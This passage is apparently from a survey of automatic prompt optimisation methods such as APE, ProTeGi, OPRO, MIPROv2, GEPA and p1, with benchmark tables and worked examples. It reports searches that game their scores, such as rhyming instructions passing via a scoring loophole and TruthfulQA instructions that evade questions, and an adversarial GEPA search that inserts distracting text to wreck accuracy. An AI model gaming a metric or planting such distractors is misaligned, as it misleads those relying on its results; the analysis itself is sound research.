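Suppose the answer should be "mice". With one instruction, the model gives "mice" a probability of 40% but gives "mouses" a higher one. With another instruction, the probability of "mice" is 0.1%. Execution accuracy is 0 in both cases, but the log probabilities of "mice" are −0.9 and −6.9, which shows that the first instruction nearly worked.

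Zhou and colleagues expected this finer scale to help when most candidates are poor. But when they scored 250 instructions for each of the 24 tasks, execution accuracy correlated better with accuracy on test questions, so they made execution accuracy their default. That comparison used only ten test questions per task, and the early counts are mixed. With the forward template, instructions chosen by execution accuracy matched humans on 19 tasks, compared with 14 for those chosen by log probability, but with the reverse template the counts were 13 and 16.

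The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw five labelled pairs at random and have the optimiser model propose instructions. Repeat with other pairs until there are about 50 candidates.
2. Score every candidate on a small random subset of the labelled questions.
3. Keep the best-scoring candidates and discard the others.
4. Score the survivors on questions they haven't met yet, update their averages, and discard again.
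5. Optionally, have the model write variations of the survivors and add these to the pool.
6. When only a few candidates remain, score them on all the labelled questions and return the best.

The growing subsets save money because a few questions are usually enough to identify a bad instruction. In the code that Zhou and colleagues released, the simplest setting runs 20 rounds. Each round tests 16 of the 50 candidates on five questions, favouring candidates with high scores or few tests so far. This takes 1,600 tests in total, whereas testing all 50 candidates on 100 questions each would take 5,000.

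### A small example

Suppose the model proposes three instructions for the five pairs cat → cats, book → books, tree → trees, box → boxes and leaf → leaves. For simplicity, assume the target model follows each one exactly.

| Candidate | dog, table, river, bus | baby, knife, mouse, church, man, tomato | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plural of the word. | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Add "s" to the end of the word. | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 10 |
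| Write a longer form of the word. | 0 of 4 | – | – |

"Write a longer form of the word" fits all five pairs but fails on every new word, and APE drops it after four questions. APE keeps "Add 's'" after the first round, where it scores lower than the right instruction only because it gets "bus" wrong. If the first four words had all been regular, the two instructions would have tied.

Real models are less literal. When Honovich and colleagues gave InstructGPT this task, 24% of its proposals were "Add 's' to the end of each word". Given that instruction, the model often wrote the correct plural anyway, including "lives" for "life". For the passive-voice task, the older GPT-3 proposed "The friend wrote the following output:", which isn't an instruction, but it often led InstructGPT to rephrase the sentence in the passive and scored higher than InstructGPT's own proposals. Execution accuracy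 measures an instruction's effect on the model, so APE will keep a senseless instruction if it produces the right outputs.

### Why 50 candidates, and why rewriting them added little

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidate instructions from 4 to 128 on six tasks. Accuracy rose throughout, though by smaller and smaller amounts, and reached the human level at 64. They chose 50 as the default, which gives most of the benefit with less computation.

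A short calculation shows why the gains level off. If a share $p$ of the model's proposals are good, the chance that at least one of $m$ candidates is good is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If $p$ is 5%, the chance that the pool contains at least one good instruction is 19% with 4 candidates, 92% with 50 and 99.9% with 128. With a pool that large, the problem is recognising the good instruction. Sampling many candidates explains why APE could find good instructions even with small models, which rarely propose one. More candidates also inflate the winner's validation score.

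Step 5, the rewriting, was meant for tasks where the first pool of instructions is poor. It raised the pool's average quality for about three rounds, but the top instruction usually stayed the same. On six tasks, rewriting helped slightly where APE trailed the human instructions and made little difference elsewhere, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Rewriting may have helped so little partly because they asked the model for a variation that keeps the meaning, without telling it which questions the instruction got wrong. Such a request can improve the wording of a correct instruction but is unlikely to repair one that describes the wrong task.

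More labelled examples don't necessarily improve APE's results. *Prompt-MII* (2025) reran APE on classification tasks with its original settings, using half the examples to propose instructions and half to score them. APE's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.358 with 50 examples and 0.356 with 100.

### Results against human instructions

The main experiment used the 24 induction tasks, which range from finding the first letter of a word to translation and judging film reviews. InstructGPT generated the instructions and also answered the queries without exemplars. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over five runs and summarised them across tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. APE scored 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human instructions.

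APE's lead was smaller in the first version of the paper, where its interquartile mean was 0.765 and it matched or beat the human instructions on 19 of the 24 tasks. The team then found better settings for the number of proposals and sets of pairs, and reran the five tasks where APE had fallen short. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 100% on the passive-voice task, and from 12.6% to 61.2% on picking the animals out of a list. The revised paper counts all 24 tasks as human-level, although three of the five reruns still scored below the human instructions, by up to one point.

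APE's score of 0.810 is probably slightly inflated, because its settings were adjusted on the same benchmark used to measure it. The retuning accounts for 4.5 points of APE's 6.1-point lead over the human instructions, which had no second round of adjustment.

Honovich and colleagues recruited college graduates, showed them the same puzzle with five input-output pairs, and asked them for the instruction. They collected ten instructions per task and discarded any that described the task wrongly. The annotators were trying to describe the task correctly, not to find the wording that would make InstructGPT perform best, and nobody ranked their instructions by score. By contrast, APE tested a large pool of instructions on the model that would use them and kept the best one.

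The comparison therefore shows that a tested instruction beats an untested one by a modest margin, but it can't show that the model writes better instructions than people do. InstructGPT's untested guesses scored 43.6%, which suggests that this model, at least, writes worse ones. Zhou and colleagues found that APE beat those guesses on every task, and most of its gain came from selecting among candidates. A person who tried 50 phrasings on the same labelled questions would have had the same advantage, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

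A second test used 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult problems for language models. Scores were normalised so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert. APE beat the human-written instruction on 13 tasks, tied on four and lost on four, so Zhou and colleagues report that it "improves or matches" on 17 of 21. APE averaged 21.9, compared with 16.0 for the human instructions. A third of that lead comes from the object-counting task, where the score rose from 2 to 44. The largest loss was on a task about humorous misspellings of names, where the score fell from 1.3 to −14.7.

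In five of the 13 wins, the human instruction had scored below random guessing. On one of these tasks, which involves following directions, APE raised the score from −8 to 12. Such gains are useful, but they are stronger evidence that InstructGPT handled the original wording poorly than that it solves the task well with the new one.

The 24 induction tasks are still in use. When *BayesPO* (2026) reran APE on them, the winning instruction for antonyms, which scored 75%, correctly asked for the opposite of the word but then continued, "However, I'm glad that there's no instruction to do that". APE doesn't edit its candidates, so irrelevant text like this stays in the prompt if the score is high enough.

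### A better phrase for eliciting reasoning

Zhou and colleagues also used APE to look for a better phrase than "Let's think step by step". They first prompted InstructGPT with that phrase to write reasoning for a set of questions, and removed every chain of thought that ended in a wrong answer. Then they had APE search for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining chains as likely as possible.

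The winning instruction was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". With it, InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Those gains amount to about 20 problems out of 600 and 30 out of 1,319. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain. Across twelve reasoning tasks, the new phrase did better on six.

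The filter had removed the problems answered incorrectly with the old phrase, so the search could not target them directly. It favored phrases that made the existing good solutions more likely, in the hope that these phrases would also help on new problems.

This is the only part of APE's work that bears directly on chain-of-thought prompting, and the human baseline is again zero-shot. The new phrase still scored lower than Manual-CoT's hand-written exemplars on both datasets. Later searches found stronger phrases, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports zero-shot instructions that beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on GSM8K.

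### Instructions that fail once exemplars are added

APE selects instructions by their zero-shot accuracy, but people often want to add exemplars afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that exemplars with an APE instruction did as well as or better than exemplars alone on 21 of 24 tasks. However, in the early experiments, APE's instructions matched human ones on 19 tasks without exemplars but on only 12 when both had exemplars. Perhaps exemplars already show the model what to do, so the exact wording of the instruction matters less.

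The most striking failure was on the rhyming task, where the model has to produce a word that rhymes with the query. Four of the five instructions that APE selected asked only for the query word back in capitals or with a capital first letter, yet they scored 99% or 100%. This happened because the scoring program converted the reply to lower case and accepted any word in the query's rhyming group, which included the query itself. An instruction that did ask for rhymes scored 55%.

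When Zhou and colleagues added exemplars with real rhymes, scores for the four capitalising instructions fell to between 3% and 39% because the exemplars contradicted the instructions. The rhyming instruction's score rose to 61%. A person reading the selected instructions would have noticed the problem immediately.

This loophole also affects the main result. APE's best instructions for the 24 tasks have an interquartile mean of about 0.868, which falls to 0.839 if the perfect score for rhymes is replaced with the 55% scored without the loophole. A drop of that size would remove nearly half of APE's lead over the human instructions, though the published lead comes from averages over runs, where the effect may be somewhat smaller.

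Adding exemplars can also hurt a sensible instruction that exploits no loophole. For the task of finding a word's second letter, one such instruction scored 84% alone and 69% with exemplars. In Honovich and colleagues' test, the same model scored only 34% from five exemplars without an instruction, so exemplars for this task seem to lower its accuracy. A wrong instruction, to find the first vowel, scored 60% alone and 62% with exemplars, presumably because the second letter of a short noun is often its first vowel.

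The remedy is to score candidate instructions in the same prompt format that will be used later. When Zhou and colleagues selected instructions with the exemplars included, the results were mostly similar or slightly better, and the search could find instructions that were consistent with the exemplars.

### Truthful answers through silence

The rhyming score had a bug, but a search can also go wrong when its score works as intended. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, collected 817 questions that tempt people into repeating a misconception, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question gets a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues pointed this out and added a second measure, informativeness, which is high when an answer helps to settle the question.

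Zhou and colleagues had InstructGPT propose 200 instructions and scored them on 100 of the questions for truthfulness, informativeness, and the share of answers that were both. The table gives averages on the other 717 questions for the ten instructions that did best on each measure.

| Target of the search | True (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 91 | 29 | 20 |
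| Informativeness | 65 | 76 | 41 |
| Both together | 68 | 74 | 41 |

When APE searched for instructions that made answers more truthful, it found ones that let the model avoid the question. One of the two top instructions, which both scored 95%, told the model not to answer anything about religion, politics or personal opinion. Others reminded it that it could decline to answer. These instructions raised truthfulness by more than 20 points over the other searches but halved the share of answers that were both true and useful.

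The instructions also did what the score rewarded on the 717 new questions, as they had on the original 100, so a separate test set gives no protection here. The only fix is a better score. Searching for both truth and informativeness gave 41%. Searching for informativeness alone did equally well, probably because the answers InstructGPT did give were true often enough.

The human prompt in this experiment reached about 30% on the combined measure, but it is a poor baseline. Lin and colleagues wrote it as instructions to a Professor Smith, who should avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It also includes six trivia exemplars, one of which shows the professor declining to answer, so this few-shot prompt encourages the model to decline too. Lin and colleagues deliberately didn't tune it on any TruthfulQA question, whereas APE's instructions had no exemplars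 but were tuned using 100 questions. Zhou and colleagues say that their numbers aren't comparable with the original benchmark, which forbids such tuning, and that the human baseline wasn't carefully chosen.

The trade-off also appears in model training. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for abstaining makes it abstain too much, while penalising abstention makes it make more things up. Treating abstention as neutral worked best.

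### What the search costs

APE needs labelled questions and many calls to the target model, and Zhou and colleagues warn users of their code that it can be expensive. In their cost analysis, using small models to propose instructions made the whole search more expensive, even though those models cost much less per token. In September 2022, the smallest model cost $0.0004 per thousand tokens and the largest cost $0.02.

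Zhou and colleagues recommend a large model trained to follow instructions as the optimiser, since it writes shorter and better candidates. Length matters because scoring costs more than proposing, and the target model has to read the instruction again for every question. Small models wrote long instructions, many of which reached the limit of 50 tokens. Testing 50 candidates of that length on ten questions adds 25,000 tokens, or $0.50 at the price of the largest model, while candidates of ten tokens would add only $0.10.

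The search is a one-off expense, whereas exemplars add tokens to every query. APE's instructions used as little as a tenth of the tokens in a set of exemplars, and the best of them reached similar accuracy with about a fifth. Suppose a search makes 1,600 calls of 50 tokens each, for a total of 80,000 tokens or $1.60. If the resulting instruction replaces exemplars and saves 200 tokens per query, the search pays for itself after 400 queries. This excludes the cost of labelling the questions, which will be larger for many tasks.

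### Using an instruction on another model

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether an instruction found with one model works on another. On six tasks, they gave the original GPT-3 the instructions found with InstructGPT, and vice versa. Accuracy dropped considerably in both cases. It dropped less with human-written instructions, which nobody had fitted to either model.

The model that proposes the candidates seems to matter less. Codex and OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, produced instructions nearly as good as InstructGPT's own when InstructGPT did the scoring and the answering. GLM-130B did worst, because its training in filling gaps led it to write very short text. It is more important to score the candidates on the model that will use them, so anyone who switches to a new target model should at least repeat the scoring.

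GPT-3 followed human-written instructions poorly but did far better with the ones it found itself. Many of these weren't ordinary instructions. For film reviews, the selected instruction, which scored 91%, asked for a reaction to the film *Julie & Julia*, followed by a series of short reviews labelled "positive" and "negative". Some of OPT's instructions also contained solved examples, which Zhou and colleagues note makes them closer to few-shot prompts. A search that allows any text as the instruction can therefore produce such examples, so a comparison between "zero-shot" prompts may have a few-shot prompt on one side.

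## Later methods: learning from errors and optimising both parts

APE rewrites an instruction by prompting a model for a variation with the same meaning, without telling it what went wrong. Later methods keep the loop of proposing and scoring instructions, but also give the optimiser model information such as the target model's mistakes or the scores of earlier instructions. Some also search for exemplars, which raises the question of whether effort is better spent on the instruction or the exemplars.

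### Written criticism of errors: ProTeGi

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProTeGi, a method that starts from a hand-written prompt and has a model criticise it. ProTeGi repeats four steps.

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of 64 labelled texts and collect the wrong answers.
2. Show the optimiser model four wrong answers at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
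3. For each reason, ask for a corrected prompt, then for two paraphrases of it.
4. Score a random eight of the new prompts that came from each current one, and keep the best four overall for the next round.

One iteration in the paper began with the prompt "Is the following text hate speech?" The target model wrongly answered yes for an angry comment that called a prison sentence in New Zealand too light and asked whether Muslim lives don't matter. The optimiser model's criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit, so sarcasm could mislead the target model. The corrected prompt asked whether the text targets a group because of its religion, gender or another personal characteristic. APE-style paraphrasing of the original prompt produced only "Is the text that follows offensive?"

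The corrected prompt is more precise than the paraphrase, but it doesn't mention sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues think its new definition of hate speech came from the model's training rather than from the criticism. On another task, detecting attempts to get round a model's safety rules, the target model missed a request for child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The new prompt changed the task to detecting whether a message was about child grooming. A criticism drawn from a few errors can easily produce a prompt like this, so step 4 matters as much as the criticism.

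Like APE's released code, ProTeGi saves calls by favouring prompts with high scores or few tests so far. It can do this by always testing the prompt with the highest value of

$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score, $N(p)$ is the number of tests it has had, $t$ is the current round of testing and $c$ sets the bonus for prompts with few tests. With a budget of 50 tests per prompt, this rule gave an F1 score of 0.85 on the safety task, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of tests.

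Across four classification tasks with GPT-3.5, ProTeGi scored 15.3% higher than the starting prompts and 3.9% higher than an APE-style search with the same number of candidates. Engineers had written the starting prompts "in one quick pass", so the 15.3% is a gain over a first draft. Each score is the highest among the four final prompts, which may favour a method whose candidates vary more. In a test with a smaller budget and 12 repetitions, ProTeGi was one to five points more accurate than the APE-style search. Performance peaked after about three rounds on every task, and Pryzant and colleagues suspect overfitting or a search stuck near a mediocre prompt.

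The criticisms in ProTeGi are called "textual gradients", after the gradients a numerical optimiser uses to adjust a model's weights. The analogy is loose because a small enough step against a true gradient reduces the error, while a written criticism may be wrong. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison in its title. PromptAgent, a similar method, also relies on criticism but plans its edits with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of changes and returns to the most promising branches.

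### Past prompts with their scores: OPRO

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* introduced OPRO, which shows the optimiser model no criticism. The model gets a list of earlier instructions with their accuracies, from worst to best, and a few sample questions. It then writes up to eight new instructions. A shortened request, with invented scores, might look like this:

```
Earlier instructions and their scores:
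"Solve the problem."          52
"Let's think about it."       60
"Let's think step by step."   71

Write a new instruction that will score higher.
```

The optimiser model might propose eight instructions, including "Work through the problem one step at a time". OPRO scores them, adds them to the list and sends the request again with the best instructions so far. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) prints an OPRO request beside one from PE2, a method closer to ProTeGi. The PE2 request includes wrong answers and asks the model to explain them, while OPRO's leaves the model to find a pattern in the scores.

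Models can find such patterns in simple cases. When the task was to minimise a function of two numbers, and the value had fallen from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was more likely than the two other models to try (8, 4) next. Finding the shortest route through 50 points was harder. GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best one, and the two weaker models' routes were 133% and 220% longer.

OPRO's best-known instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L as the target model. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, and using no instruction scored 34.0%. The words "Take a deep breath" probably aren't essential, because "Break this down" scored 79.9%. APE's best phrase, which had beaten "Let's think step by step" on InstructGPT, scored only 58.8% with PaLM 2-L. The comparison uses the OPRO instructions with the highest test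 scores, which inflates their lead a little, but an eight-point gap on 1,319 questions is too large for that alone to explain.

OPRO's performance depends heavily on the optimiser model. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) had each of five models optimise instructions for itself on GSM8K. With Gemini-Pro, OPRO scored 76.9%, compared with 71.3% for the standard phrase. With LLaMA-2-70B, OPRO selected "The correlation is present", which scored 28.0%, compared with 39.4% for the standard phrase and 48.7% for a prompt with two exemplars. OPRO also scored lower than the standard phrase on two of the three smaller models.

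As with APE's template, the wording of the request to the optimiser model affects the results. With LLaMA-2-13B, four versions of the request led to final scores between 10.4% and 31.2%. The search also requires a lot of computation. Each round tested up to eight instructions on about 258 questions, so 100 rounds could take about 206,000 calls to the target model. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr put the total time with Gemini-Pro at 21 hours, compared with four hours for using the standard phrase.

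### Searching instructions and exemplars together: DSPy and MIPRO

DSPy is an open-source framework for building programs from several language model calls, each with its own prompt. It gets exemplars by running the program on labelled questions and keeping the runs that end in a correct answer. In its simplest search, DSPy draws random sets of these exemplars, scores each set on the validation questions and keeps the best.

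DSPy's MIPRO optimiser searches for instructions and exemplars at the same time. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, MIPROv2. At its most thorough setting, MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of exemplars for each prompt, which gives 324 combinations for a program with one prompt and about 105,000 for a program with two. It can't test them all, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from past trials which combinations are worth trying. Suppose the first four trials go as follows.

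| Trial | Instruction | Exemplar set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 58 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 71 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 69 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 55 |

Both good trials used exemplar set 2 and neither bad one did, while instructions A and B each appeared in one good trial and one bad one. The optimiser will therefore probably try set 2 next, perhaps with an untested instruction C, and use the score to update its predictions. By comparing scores across a series of trials, it can work out which part of a prompt is responsible for a good result, which it can't do from a single score.

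In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, MIPROv2 needed 2,270 to 6,926 runs of the program per task. Each run can involve several model calls.

### Reflective evolution: GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to learn more from each run. Like ProTeGi, it has a model explain what went wrong, but it gives that model the record of the whole run, including the reasoning and any searches, along with written feedback from the scoring program. For a coding task, the feedback can include the compiler's error messages.

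A typical iteration can be reconstructed from the finished prompt for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The program searches once, summarises the results and writes a second search query. The starting instruction for that query is only to produce it from the question and the summary. For example, a question might ask for the population of Madeira, and the first search might return an article about one small parish there.

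1. GEPA runs the program on three training questions. On this one, the target model paraphrases the original question as its second query and finds nothing new.
2. The scoring program lists the articles that the search should have found but didn't.
3. The optimiser model reads the instruction, the records, the scores and this feedback. It adds advice not to paraphrase the question but to search for the wider region.
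4. GEPA reruns the same three questions with the new instruction. If the average score rises, it scores the instruction on all 300 validation questions and adds it to the pool.

GEPA also differs from earlier methods in how it chooses which instruction to improve next. Suppose that instruction A solves validation questions 1 to 6 and B solves 5 to 8. A greedy search would work only on A. GEPA keeps both, because each is the best on some questions and B may contain advice that A lacks. It chooses each with probability proportional to the number of questions on which it is best or tied, here six to four. With Qwen3-8B on four tasks, this rule led to an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always improving the top instruction and 54.0 for keeping the top four, as ProTeGi does.

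The table shows the main results for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, both parts | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several articles) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following exact constraints) | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (withholding private details) | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
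| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA came first on all six tasks, although its lead over instruction-only MIPROv2 was under one point on IFBench and HoVer. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the ten-point gain on it amounts to three questions. The starting prompts were bare, so these gains are weak evidence of how GEPA compares with a careful human prompt.

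On Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task. GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 runs and 90 to 450 labelled examples. Most of its runs were for validation. The 6,871 runs for HotpotQA were enough for at most 22 complete passes through its 300 validation questions. The GPT-4.1 Mini experiments with GEPA cost $86 in total, or about $14 per task.

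GEPA's instructions transferred well to another model, unlike APE's. Instructions evolved for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, more than MIPROv2 gained by optimising prompts directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. Detailed advice about a task may transfer better than a phrase that happens to suit one model.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score so that GEPA searched for harmful additions to a prompt. GEPA inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the instruction for presenting the answer. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in.

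### Which questions to search on: p1

All these methods rely on scores to tell good instructions from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, asked when the scores contain enough information to do so. Suppose $N$ instructions each get $M$ attempts at one question, and instruction $n$ leads to a correct answer with probability $p_n$. The expected variance of the measured scores has two parts:

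$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{\langle p_n(1-p_n)\rangle}{M}+\operatorname{Var}(p_n)$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the instructions. The first part comes from chance. The second part is the variance of the true success rates, which comes from real differences between the instructions. For two instructions with true success rates of 50% and 60%, the chance part is $0.1225/M$ and the real part is 0.0025, so the two are equal when each instruction gets $M = 49$ attempts.

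Adding questions reduces the variation due to chance, but it can also average out real differences between instructions. If instruction A succeeds 80% of the time on one question and 40% on another, while B does the reverse, both average 60%, and the large difference between them on each question disappears. Gao and colleagues found that this often happens on AIME. On IFBench, an instruction that helps with one question tends to help with others.

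The p1 method keeps only the few training questions on which candidate instructions differ most in their true success rates. It then trains the optimiser model by reinforcement learning to write better instructions, leaving the target model unchanged. Training on two AIME 2024 questions raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. Training on all 30 questions gave 47.2% and 54.6%, practically no improvement.

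That pair was the best of five selections, and the others changed the AIME 2025 score by between −2.1 and +3.1 points. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best gain was 1.4 points. On IFBench, training on fewer questions gave lower scores. Qwen3-4B started at 35.0% and reached 39.5% after training on all 64 questions, 37.4% after 16 and 35.4% after one. Discarding questions seems to help only when different instructions work best for different questions.

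The method doesn't save labels, because every question needs a known answer before p1 can choose among them. It doesn't save computation either. To measure the variances on AIME, Gao and colleagues generated 61,440 answers (128 for each of 16 instructions on 30 questions), and they allowed three days on four high-end processors for each training run.

They also ran GEPA on AIME 2024 and found no gain on AIME 2025 (46.9% against 47.0%). Agrawal and colleagues, who used 90 questions and other models, did find a gain. GEPA's instruction included a rule for one specific kind of geometry problem, about line segments of length one, while p1's was to think aloud, including doubts and dead ends. Gao and colleagues conclude that GEPA memorises its training questions. This is partly by design, since GEPA prompts the optimiser model for "all niche and domain specific factual information" about the task.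 Such facts help on HotpotQA but seldom on new competition problems.

### Instructions crossed with exemplars

Wan and colleagues tested whether the instruction or the exemplars matter more by combining five ways of getting an instruction with six ways of choosing exemplars. They ran all 30 combinations on 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, with PaLM 2 as the target model.

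The starting instruction was "Let's think step by step". Each instruction search could score 32 candidates on about 50 validation questions, or roughly 1,600 calls per task. Each few-shot prompt contained three exemplars, which were questions the target model had answered correctly during validation, together with its own reasoning. They were chosen at random, by similarity to the query, by clustering as in Auto-CoT, by a random search that scored 32 sets on the validation questions, or by a swap search. The swap search scored eight random sets and then repeatedly changed one exemplar in the best set, also with 32 evaluations in all.

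The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Instruction | No exemplars | Random | Most similar | Clustered | Random search | Swap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting phrase | 60.30 | 66.91 | 66.09 | 66.74 | 71.16 | 72.92 |
| APE | 64.96 | 69.11 | 69.01 | 70.81 | 75.88 | 76.25 |
| ProTeGi | 68.13 | 70.81 | 70.01 | 69.25 | 75.90 | 77.29 |
| PromptAgent | 65.66 | 67.65 | 67.82 | 67.35 | 72.51 | 72.77 |
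| OPRO | 63.04 | 68.50 | 68.33 | 67.57 | 73.02 | 73.06 |

For the same number of evaluations, searching for exemplars improved scores more than searching for an instruction. The swap search added 12.6 points with the starting phrase, while ProTeGi, the best instruction search, added 7.8. Adding three random exemplars to ProTeGi's instruction raised its score to 70.8%, but the starting phrase with searched exemplars still scored higher, reaching 71.5% even when the swap search had only half its budget. Using 20 random exemplars scored no higher than using three.

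The winning exemplars often showed a method the model could copy. On a task about who is lying, each solution went through the speakers in order, settling one at a time, and accuracy with the starting phrase rose from 55.5% to 93.5%. On a task about spotting sarcasm, the best exemplars gave the answer with no reasoning. The model performed better because it also answered directly, even though the instruction was to proceed in stages.

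Searching both parts worked best, but it doesn't have to take twice as many evaluations. Wan and colleagues also divided a single budget of 32 evaluations between the two searches. With APE, every split they tried beat using all 32 on one part, and using eight for the instruction and 24 for the exemplars did nearly as well as two full searches.

The APE row is for a modified version of the 2022 method. Wan and colleagues had APE paraphrase "Let's think step by step" because instructions inferred from input-output pairs averaged only 56.7%, lower than the phrase itself scored. The inferred instructions often described the task well but led the model to answer without reasoning. APE's score of 64.96% therefore partly reflects its human-written starting prompt.

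### Why clustering did not beat random choice

With the starting phrase, clustered exemplars scored 66.74% and random ones 66.91%. The test sets contain about 5,000 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points and the two scores are indistinguishable. Clustered exemplars scored higher than random ones with APE's instruction and lower with the other three. Across all ten comparisons, including the repeats on two Gemini models, random exemplars scored higher in seven.

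The filter may have already done most of what clustering is meant to do. Auto-CoT clusters questions partly to keep one mistake from recurring across exemplars, but Wan and colleagues used only exemplars with correct answers, which left few mistakes to repeat. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, clustering should come out ahead when the comparison is repeated without the filter.

Other explanations are possible. Three clusters can't cover many types of question, and many BIG-Bench Hard tasks follow a template, which leaves clustering little to separate. There is also some evidence that selection matters even when the answers are correct. In the Auto-CoT experiments, when all the solutions were correct, questions near the centre of a cluster still made better exemplars than random ones from the same cluster.

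### Generalisation gaps and hidden exemplars

A prompt's generalisation gap is the difference between its validation score and its test score. Wan and colleagues found a smaller gap for searched exemplars than for searched instructions in every combination of model and benchmark they compared. The gap mattered most on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with small validation sets. There, searching for an instruction raised validation accuracy at least as much as searching for exemplars did, but the gain didn't carry over to the test questions. ProTeGi's instruction scored 69.7% on the test set without exemplars and 70.8% with random ones. The starting phrase with searched exemplars scored 72.8%.

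Searched exemplars also worked better when labelled data was scarce. With only five or ten validation questions per task, ProTeGi did no better than the phrase it started from, whereas the exemplar search performed only slightly worse than it did with more data. This is probably because the exemplar search can only choose among solutions the model has already produced, while ProTeGi can tailor an instruction to the peculiarities of a few questions.

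Some of the optimised instructions contained exemplars, as did some that APE had found for GPT-3. ProTeGi gives the optimiser model the questions that the target model got wrong, and the optimiser sometimes copies them into the new instruction. Its best instruction for a task about the order of adjectives included four such questions with worked answers, along with the leftover note "Label: a Prediction: b". Wan and colleagues edited this instruction to measure what each part contributed.

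| Version of the instruction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting phrase | 55.5 |
| ProTeGi's text without the copied questions | 71.0 |
| Copied questions only | 80.5 |
| Everything | 84.5 |

The copied questions alone did better than the text alone, although the text also helped considerably. The text was inconsistent, since its list of rules put opinion before size and its memory aid reversed that order.

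### The same question on newer models

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and later models follow instructions better. Wan and colleagues repeated part of the grid on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The starting phrase scored 75.1%, ProTeGi's instruction scored 80.4%, and the starting phrase with exemplars from the random search scored 83.3%. Exemplars still added more than the instruction, though by a smaller margin than on PaLM 2. Putting every correctly answered validation question into the prompt gave 80.4%, which was lower than the score with three well-chosen questions.

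Agrawal and colleagues reached a different answer in 2025. GEPA writes only instructions, yet it beat MIPROv2, which optimises both parts, on every task with both of their models. When they repeated the test of generalisation gaps, GEPA's instructions now had the smaller gap. They attribute these results to both newer models and GEPA's design, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed, because GEPA and MIPROv2 differ in much more than their use of exemplars.

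On GPT-4.1 Mini, adding exemplars to MIPROv2's search raised the average score from 57.1 to 58.7, but the whole gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 20 points. Across the other five tasks, the version with exemplars averaged 2.2 points lower. Long exemplars also make every query more expensive, and GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA's prompts often consist of detailed rules, unlike the copied questions that Wan and colleagues found. But these rules can also include specific examples. The HotpotQA prompt illustrates its rule about wider regions with the case of a small parish and supplies a ready-made query, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

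## Accuracy of automatic and hand-written prompts

Most of the scores come from papers that introduce a method, and the people who designed the method also chose the human prompts it was compared with. Other teams have since compared automatic and hand-written prompts on other tasks and models, with conflicting results. In one comparison, human-written instructions scored higher than every automatic method when prompts had no exemplars. In another, GEPA beat a hand-written prompt by 20 points.

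### Seven sources of instructions on 13 open models

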